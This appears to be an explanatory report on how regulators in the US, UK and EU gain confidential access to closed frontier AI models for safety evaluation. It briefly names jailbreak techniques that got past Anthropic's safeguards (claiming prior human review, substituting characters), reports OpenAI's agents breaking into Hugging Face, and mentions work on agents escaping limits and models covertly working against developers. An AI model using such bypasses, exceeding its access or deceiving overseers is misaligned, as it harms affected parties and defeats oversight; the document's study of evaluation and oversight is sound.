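# Structured Access Pilots for Frontier AI Models: Confidentiality and Evaluation Methods

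## What is a structured access pilot, and what would it test?

A structured access pilot is a time-limited trial in which a regulator, or a body acting for it, tests a company's closed AI model under controlled conditions. The developer, the company that trained and controls the model, keeps possession of it and lets the regulator perform certain operations, such as asking the model questions or reading some of its internal signals. At the end, the parties decide whether to keep, change or drop the arrangement.

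People want such a trial because of how companies distribute their most capable systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them private and sell use of the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call models with private weights "closed" in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the London defence think tank RUSI.

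A paying customer's access is a poor basis for judging how dangerous a model is. Commercial models have filters and are trained to refuse some requests, so a tester who gets no answer to a question about nerve agents cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that query limits can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics, and that testing a model after its release is too late to influence the release. Better access requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and the Commission's spokesman welcomed the offer. The Decoder concluded in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*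 that European regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Where the idea came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the approach under that name, with customers in mind more than inspectors. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models and code a laboratory should publish and which it should hold back. Shevlane thought this debate was too narrow, because a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API to approved users, with rules on what they could build.

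Withholding information is a clumsy substitute for structured access, as Shevlane showed with the example of DialoGPT. Microsoft researchers worried that this chatbot would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had the full chatbot. An interface gives the developer finer control, because the developer can choose who uses the model, monitor what they do, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, whereas a published file cannot be recalled. Shevlane called these restrictions use controls. He paired them with controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

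Two of his suggestions are relevant to regulators. An outside researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Governments could also set rules for access, including a minimum that developers must give to outside researchers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed the literature, interviewed AI researchers about what they needed, and recommended a "research API" that would give outsiders the least access sufficient for their work. The access researchers needed varied greatly between research areas, so a regulator cannot ask for "researcher access" and expect it to suit every test.

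### How far an evaluator can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies terms from software testing to describe how much access an evaluator has to an AI model. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, such as a question about growing a bacterium and the model's answer. Grey-box access adds some internal information. For example, the evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which could show that the right answer came a close second to the wrong one. White-box access is full access to the internals, so the evaluator can trace the signals inside the network while it works on an answer, or retrain the model to find out whether it has a dormant harmful ability.

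Access also varies by which version of the model the evaluator gets. A helpful-only model, which the developer would never sell, is a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It will try to explain how to attack a power station's control system, which the ordinary version will decline to do, so a bad attempt is some evidence that it lacks the skill. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, the shallowest level, because the evaluator still sees only text.

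Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) from grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put them in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An agreement that promised only "grey-box access" would therefore leave unclear whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to give the parties a common language.

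Researchers disagree about how much access a regulator needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and that its results reflect how the system behaves in use. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is inadequate for rigorous work because there are far too many possible inputs to search from outside. They also describe an arrangement that suits a pilot well, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator may run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

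### Who is doing the testing

An external evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests the model. Several are private. METR measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue their own aims, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. These organisations test what the developer allows them to.

A government AI institute is a public body that usually has no power to compel access or to punish. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), said in an early statement of its approach that it was "not a regulator" but a "secondary check", that it did not aim to declare any system safe, and that release decisions remained with the companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements, and still lacked permanent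 legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Voluntary access can lapse for reasons unrelated to testing. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

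A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. For frontier models, the clearest example is the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will request access to a model, how it will run proceedings that can end in a fine, and how in urgent cases it may keep a model off the market before those proceedings open. Once the Commission notifies a developer of preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing.

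This is why a regulator's access differs from a researcher's, even if both ask the model the same questions. A researcher publishes results in a paper, and other researchers can dispute them. AISI gave its feedback in 2024 "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". That caveat was sensible for a young institute, but feedback given on those terms would be a very poor basis for a fine. Anything a developer shows a regulator may also be used as evidence, so the developer has a reason to show no more than it must and to dispute what the regulator finds. Advice written for cooperative testing therefore only partly applies to regulators. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, limited their security framework to private evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out government regulators.

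### Both sides have something to hide

In its early work, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The figures are long out of date, but it is still common to test a model by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. Suppose a regulator wants to put a similar but unpublished set to a closed frontier model. Either the developer must give the regulator a copy of the model, or the regulator must send the questions to the system where the developer runs it.

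OpenMined describes this two-sided secrecy problem in nearly the same terms in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The developer risks its intellectual property if it sends the model out, and the evaluator risks disclosing the test to the developer if it sends the prompts in, even through an ordinary API. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for this problem, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the reasoning holds whatever software is used.

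The developer's worst case is theft of the weights, since the thief could run the model without having paid to train it. Smaller leaks also matter. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture, and that one who tests the safety filters learns how to get round them. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it directly. A firm that reviews several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely and think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risk. A developer may agree and still hesitate, because it cannot undo a leak of the weights.

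The evaluator has less money at stake, but its loss can be just as permanent. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model then passes, and the false reassurance leaves the regulator worse off than if it had never tested. This can happen without bad faith, because questions stored in a company's logs can accidentally end up in later training data. AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and the Commission's rules allow it to require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model.

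In Shevlane's version of structured access, the developer keeps the weights and runs an outside researcher's tool on the model, which exposes the tool completely to the developer. A regulator needs a method that protects both the weights and the test. The most ambitious candidate is the double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions.

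### A result that both sides have to accept

Even if no confidential information leaks, a test score will probably change nothing unless someone has decided beforehand what should follow from it. Suppose the model answers 60% of the microbiology questions correctly. The developer can object that textbook knowledge is far from enough to make a weapon, or that the regulator tested a helpful-only version that no customer will use. If the score were 20%, the regulator could object that its staff had too little time to bring out the model's full abilities. Any of these objections might be correct, but either side can also raise them just because it dislikes the score.

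Current practice is open to such objections. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with the model, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. They say evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer test raises a different objection, because the developer may keep changing the model during the test and release a version the evaluators never saw.

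There is no settled standard either. AISI wrote in 2024 that its field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Two years later, a RUSI event on evaluator access still found no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. Casper and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose their access and methods so that others can interpret the result. Such disclosure is useful, but it comes after the test and does not commit anyone to accept the findings.

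The parties could commit themselves by agreeing on a written evaluation protocol before testing begins. The protocol would specify the model version, the tasks, the tools, the effort allowed, the scoring, and the rule for turning a score into a finding. It has to be specific enough that the developer cannot disown the result, but it cannot include the test questions themselves because they must stay secret.

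### What makes it a pilot

For a regulator, a pilot is the cautious alternative to writing all this into permanent rules straight away. It lasts for a fixed period and involves few participants, perhaps one developer and one regulator with an institute to help. It starts from questions that the parties have written down and ends in a decision. Without those questions and that decision, it would only be early access.

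A pilot can test the model, for example by checking whether it gives a novice usable help with growing a dangerous virus. It can also test the access arrangement, for example by checking whether the evaluator's staff can finish that test in 20 working days without the developer learning what they asked. Testing the arrangement does not require a dangerous model. In 2024, Anthropic and AISI did this by trying out a double-blind evaluation across their own systems with GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, and part of a public biology dataset. OpenMined, whose software they used, says the exercise gave useful feedback on security and ease of use but did not reach the real milestone, because neither side had put an actual secret at stake. A later trial did, using a proprietary Google model and unpublished prompts. OpenMined's account of that trial also focuses on who could see what,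 and it gives no scores.

A pilot with a real frontier model and a real regulator would probably have to test both the model and the access arrangement at once, and the two results can differ. If the regulator found a serious hazard but its own questions leaked during the trial, it would have good reason to act on the finding and to reject the arrangement that produced it. If everything ran smoothly and the model turned out harmless, the arrangement would have passed only its easier test, because the developer would have had no finding to dispute.

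## What access do the American and British governments have by agreement?

CAISI and AISI both test frontier models before public release, on terms they negotiated with the developers. Their agreements give a fair idea of how much developers will show a government when no law requires it.

### The American agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set the framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer.

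The Trump administration renamed the office in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from using national security as a pretext for regulation, but Tom's Hardware found that the office's core work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, was largely unchanged. In May 2026 the office signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports the renegotiation but doesn't describe what changed. Tom's Hardware described the five companies as all the major American frontier developers, although Meta is not among them.

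By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. NIST did not list the evaluations. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times, so the total doesn't show how often the government saw a model early enough to influence its release.

NIST gives a little more detail about the depth of access, saying that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) uses "sometimes" instead. NIST doesn't name the developers or explain how much they remove. Its description could fit a model with one filter switched off or a model that never refuses. A poor score from the model with one filter off would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. The agreements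 also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

SecureWorld reports that Anthropic's work with the centre exposed ways to get round the company's safeguards, such as claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or substituting characters in the text, and that Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In September, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated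 Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention. The request also matters for confidentiality, because a company that agreed terms with a standards agency will want to know who else reads the results.

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, which Congress began asking about in August. Still, in October the company Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These are a contractor's general findings and don't replace a government report on a named model.

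### What the order of June 2026 provides

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mostly about defending government computers but has one section on access to models. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

That section gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The departments had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up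 to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It only names these requirements, and the framework was supposed to define them. Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks what they see. The limit on use could matter a great deal, because the NSA gathers foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computers, and a covered model is by definition good at that. A developer would want to know whether the agency may do anything with the model besides test it.

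The order counts the government's access period back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the government is meant to see the model before those partners do. That day may come long before a public release, and there may never be one. Press accounts are imprecise about this and other points in the order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, for example, describes access for up to 30 days before models are released.

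Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The full 30 days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

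Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST as the agencies building the classified benchmark. But in the order itself, NIST's director is only a channel for consulting the Commerce secretary, whom BGR describes as a late addition. The order never mentions CAISI, even though CAISI has carried out 40 evaluations. Axios reports that the coverage threshold is also classified. The order describes the process that produces the threshold as classified and lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Axios is probably right in practice.

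Two limits of the order got less attention. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order also uses standard wording that creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a separate contract or another law. Under the order's own terms, this section of it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

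### An unpublished framework

The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with industry staff. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the administration did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

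The order doesn't classify the framework or require anyone to publish it, so outsiders know only the headings of the confidentiality terms. They also don't know who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government could be one, a question that soon mattered to Britain.

### Britain's access

The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The tests took place before and after release, in voluntary collaboration with developers. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,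 2026).

Some developers have given the AI Security Institute (AISI) much more access than a customer gets. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can go straight to its likely weak points. AISI did this work with CAISI, and its announcement refers readers to the two companies' websites for an account of how the testing went. AISI publishes some of its own results, such as the microbiology scores from its early work, but the public can't see which models it asked for and didn't get.

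In September 2026, it became public that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a group of approved partners without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, said this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House wanted American authorities to test new models before AISI did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official defended it as existing policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according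 to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request may not be the reason AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

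Parliament has had trouble getting answers directly from AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that a meeting request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The same month, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

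The voluntary accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who tests whether they work, and a board committee that follows up on the findings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, names no auditors, sets no technical standard for the audits and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also gives government testers no access. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

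CAISSI, the NSA and CISA followed up on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of its limits during training or testing. The agencies advise developers to have external evaluators assess their controls and to share details of such incidents with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

OpenAI went further in November with what it calls a pilot. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four outside organisations and published protocols covering the on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers. The table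 combines IT Pro's account of the tasks with the limits described in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Four months; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and picks the staff Apollo can talk to |
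| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

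Much of this access goes beyond a conversation with a finished model, but it falls short of what Altman promised. NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord and left out Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mother Jones is harsher, and objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessing team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, though the restrictions the magazine cites come largely from the announcements.

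Apollo's four months are an improvement on earlier practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### How good is voluntary access?

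Speed is the best argument for access by agreement. Congress has not passed a law giving CAISI permanent standing, yet five developers had agreements with it by May 2026. If the government had waited for a statute, it would probably have had no early access to any of those developers' models.

It is also reasonable to argue that voluntary agreements encourage trust and deeper access. Developers have less reason to hold things back when they can't be fined as a result, and they have shared non-public tools and models with weakened safeguards. But the developer decides how deep the access goes, and the contract may allow less than the developer promised. OpenAI reduced the access it had promised private evaluators in this way in about two months. A government without legal powers depends on the developer's consent just as those evaluators did.

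Good relations do not prevent a company from withdrawing access either. De Zoete credits AISI's access to "trusted relationships", but AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite having tested Anthropic's models for years. If the White House request was the reason, a third party's intervention mattered more than the trust between AISI and Anthropic. A British law might not have helped much, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations and Britain had no domestic release to attach a condition to.

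It is also debatable how voluntary the American arrangements are. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer in that position may sign because it fears the consequences of refusing. This makes withdrawal less likely, but it undermines the idea that the access rests on trust. Companies also gain from taking part. SecureWorld quotes a security executive who thinks participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products.

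The objection that the public can't check the terms is harder to answer. Test questions have to stay secret, and a developer might use a published cyber threshold to stay just below it. But these reasons don't apply to most confidentiality terms. Publishing a rule on how long officials may keep a developer's documents, or on who settles a dispute about publication, would not reveal any test questions or model weights. OpenAI has published its protocols for private assessors online, while the American government has not published its own terms for testing the same company's models.

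## What access can the European Commission demand by law?

The European Commission has a legal right to test a frontier model sold in the EU, whether or not the developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine. The Commission acts through its AI Office, the department in charge of these models. The detailed procedure is in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By December the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not publicly announced any tests.

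### From a question to a test

The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the current law on the first formal step, a request for information. The Commission may ask a developer for the documents the AI Act already obliges it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

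The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends such a request, and another before it asks for access to the model itself. The second covers the developer's own tests, safeguards and other internal procedures for reducing risk. The law requires neither dialogue, but *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance dialogues as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says the Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

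Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds:

- The AI Office wants to know whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most capable models.

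The Commission must request information first only if it is evaluating compliance. On a plain reading, a developer could not insist on such a request before an evaluation of systemic risk.

The Act singles out an alert from the scientific panel as a trigger for a risk evaluation. The panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to send a developer an information request, but the AI Office may decline.

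A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing, but it doesn't have to describe the test. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is the same whether the developer withholds documents or access to the model.

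### What the developer has to open up

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. Under the European Commission's more explicit implementing regulation, access may include the weights, the source code, the model's hosting infrastructure, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. Together these amount to white-box access. The regulation also allows every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. OpenAI promised its private assessors that same access and then cut it back.

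The list doesn't name helpful-only models or fine-tuning, but it probably covers both, since some employees can use helpful-only models and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a model's refusal to discuss pathogens would materially impede a biology test. A developer could still dispute this, so the Commission should name the version it wants in its request.

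Each decision has to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and set a time limit. The Commission may set minimum levels for speed and for the number of requests the system can handle, which addresses the query limits that Charnock and colleagues criticised. It may also have logging switched off, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. The regulation has no procedure for checking that the logs are off. Developers also have a reasonable case for keeping some logs, because they use them to detect stolen credentials.

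The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which limits the Commission as well. If it only wanted to score answers to biology questions, it would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights. The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means a copy on the Commission's computers or a session on the developer's. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by Heise.

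Most of this was already in the draft that the Commission put out for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the draft covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The clearest change is that the final text gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The draft gave at least 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply still can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

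### Who carries out the test

Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The office may therefore need outside help, and the regulation gives it several ways to find experts. It can publish a call for experts with selection criteria, keep a standing list from that call and choose from the list later, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

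Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The expert has to file a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, and a strict ban might leave very few candidates, since much of the expertise comes from working with developers. For example, the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, as a member. Apollo is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's assessment pilot, so the Commission would have to weigh that connection before appointing him to evaluate an OpenAI model.

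A developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. OpenAI's private assessors are in a weaker position because in many cases the company can approve each team member.

### Who may see the secrets

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the law to keep information confidential. They must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. The exceptions come from the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects whistleblowers, among others. They must also protect the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits, as well as public and national security, according to another copy of *Article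 78*. The protection for inspections could help the Commission keep its test questions secret.

The second paragraph of Article 78 requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation also applies this paragraph to outside experts and requires them to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. So Europe has at least published a rule on retention, which the American government has not done for its own framework. But the rule doesn't set a number of days for deletion, and the implementing regulation doesn't provide compensation for a developer whose secrets leak.

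More detailed rules apply once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the file. The developer gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with others' business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not be its employees, can see the documents on the file unredacted, on terms the Commission sets and sometimes only at the Commission's premises. If they go to work for the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must report this and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

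It isn't clear whether a developer could see the Commission's test questions. The right to see the file excludes the Commission's internal documents, and an unpublished question set might count as one. But the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and a developer facing a large fine over a test score will want to check the questions. Showing them only to the developer's outside technical experts would be a sensible compromise, which the regulation appears to permit but doesn't specifically provide for.

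The regulation's detailed rules on business secrets cover information that the Commission obtains for proceedings leading to a fine, but an evaluation can take place before any proceedings open. During such an evaluation, the developer would have to rely mainly on the general confidentiality duty in Article 78.

Developers can abuse confidentiality as well. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies may obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic features of a system are trade secrets. It was discussing rules for other AI systems, but the same tactic would work here. The regulation addresses this fairly well by letting the Commission require a company to justify its claim for each document and supply a shareable version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object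 before disclosure.

It is harder to judge whether the Commission can protect what it receives. When journalists asked in May how it would secure access to a frontier model, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, The Decoder reported. After an attack on the Commission's own systems in November, the spokesman said it had disabled several applications as a precaution and had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacurile cibernetice se înmulțesc la nivel global*. This gives limited reassurance to a company deciding how hard to fight a request for its model's weights.

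### The Commission chooses the method

The law is detailed about access and procedure, and almost silent about the test.

| Matter | What the law settles | What it leaves to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Up to the access employees have, if appropriate to the objectives | Which depth suits which test |
| Time | The request sets a deadline for providing access | How long the testing lasts |
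| Effort | The Commission may demand minimum speed and capacity | Tools, number of attempts, computing budget |
| Tasks and scoring | Nothing | All of it |
| Interpretation | The developer may answer preliminary findings | What score amounts to a breach or a systemic risk |

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but the field mostly lacks such standards. The scientific panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods, but nothing obliges the AI Office to publish a method or agree on one with the developer beforehand.

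There is a case for leaving the evaluation method open. A test written into law in 2024 would be useless by now, and developers could have trained their models to pass it. The drawback is that developers aren't guaranteed a chance to contest the method until after the Commission has reached preliminary findings, when both sides already know the results.

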